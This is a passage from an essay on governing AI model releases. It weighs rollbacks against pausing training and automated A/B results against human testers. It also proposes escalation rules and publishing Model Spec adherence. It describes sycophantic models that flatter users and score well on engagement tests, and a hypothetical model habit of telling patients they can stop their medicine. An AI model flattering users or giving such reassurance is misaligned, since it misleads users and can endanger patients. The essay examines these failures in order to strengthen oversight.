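A rollback needs an earlier version that still runs and has been tested for the same fault. Automatically restoring the last version can bring back a milder form of the problem. A pause costs more, and it would be excessive to stop a whole training run over an unexplained habit of mentioning goblins. A pause would be easier to justify if the habit were reassuring patients that they could stop their medicine, because each further round would add replies and labels that someone later had to check.

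### When the numbers and the testers disagree

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake that year was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers. He has a good case, because the A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and users like sycophantic models. The good result was therefore weak evidence against the testers' concern. OpenAI similarly concluded that the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures missed.

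Giving testers a permanent veto would be a mistake. They are a small group of employees who have absorbed the company's view of good behaviour, and an update that seems "slightly off" to them might only be unfamiliar. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 26, of which only eight are faulty. An objection therefore justifies a week of investigation, but is weak grounds for abandoning the update.

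It makes sense to let testers delay a release on their own authority, provided they describe the fault with examples. If the resulting test finds nothing and they still object, the decision should go to someone who isn't responsible for growth or engagement, because a sycophantic model can improve those figures. That person should give written reasons for overruling either the testers or the test results. The Grok 4.1 figures show why the rule has to cover both, since a developer can ignore a bad result as easily as it can ignore a worried tester.

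Testers should have authority over faults such as flattery, false claims and manipulation, but not over the choice between privacy and safety in the medication scenario. If a representative panel supports answer A, a tester who would tell the family has no better claim to decide than any other member of the public.

Another risk is that a company will resolve a disagreement by changing the standard. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right, but it could also turn an accident into official policy. As a safeguard, Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers publish how they make models follow their specifications and how far the models comply. If OpenAI also published each release decision with any objections from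 testers, outsiders could judge whether it is keeping its promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch.
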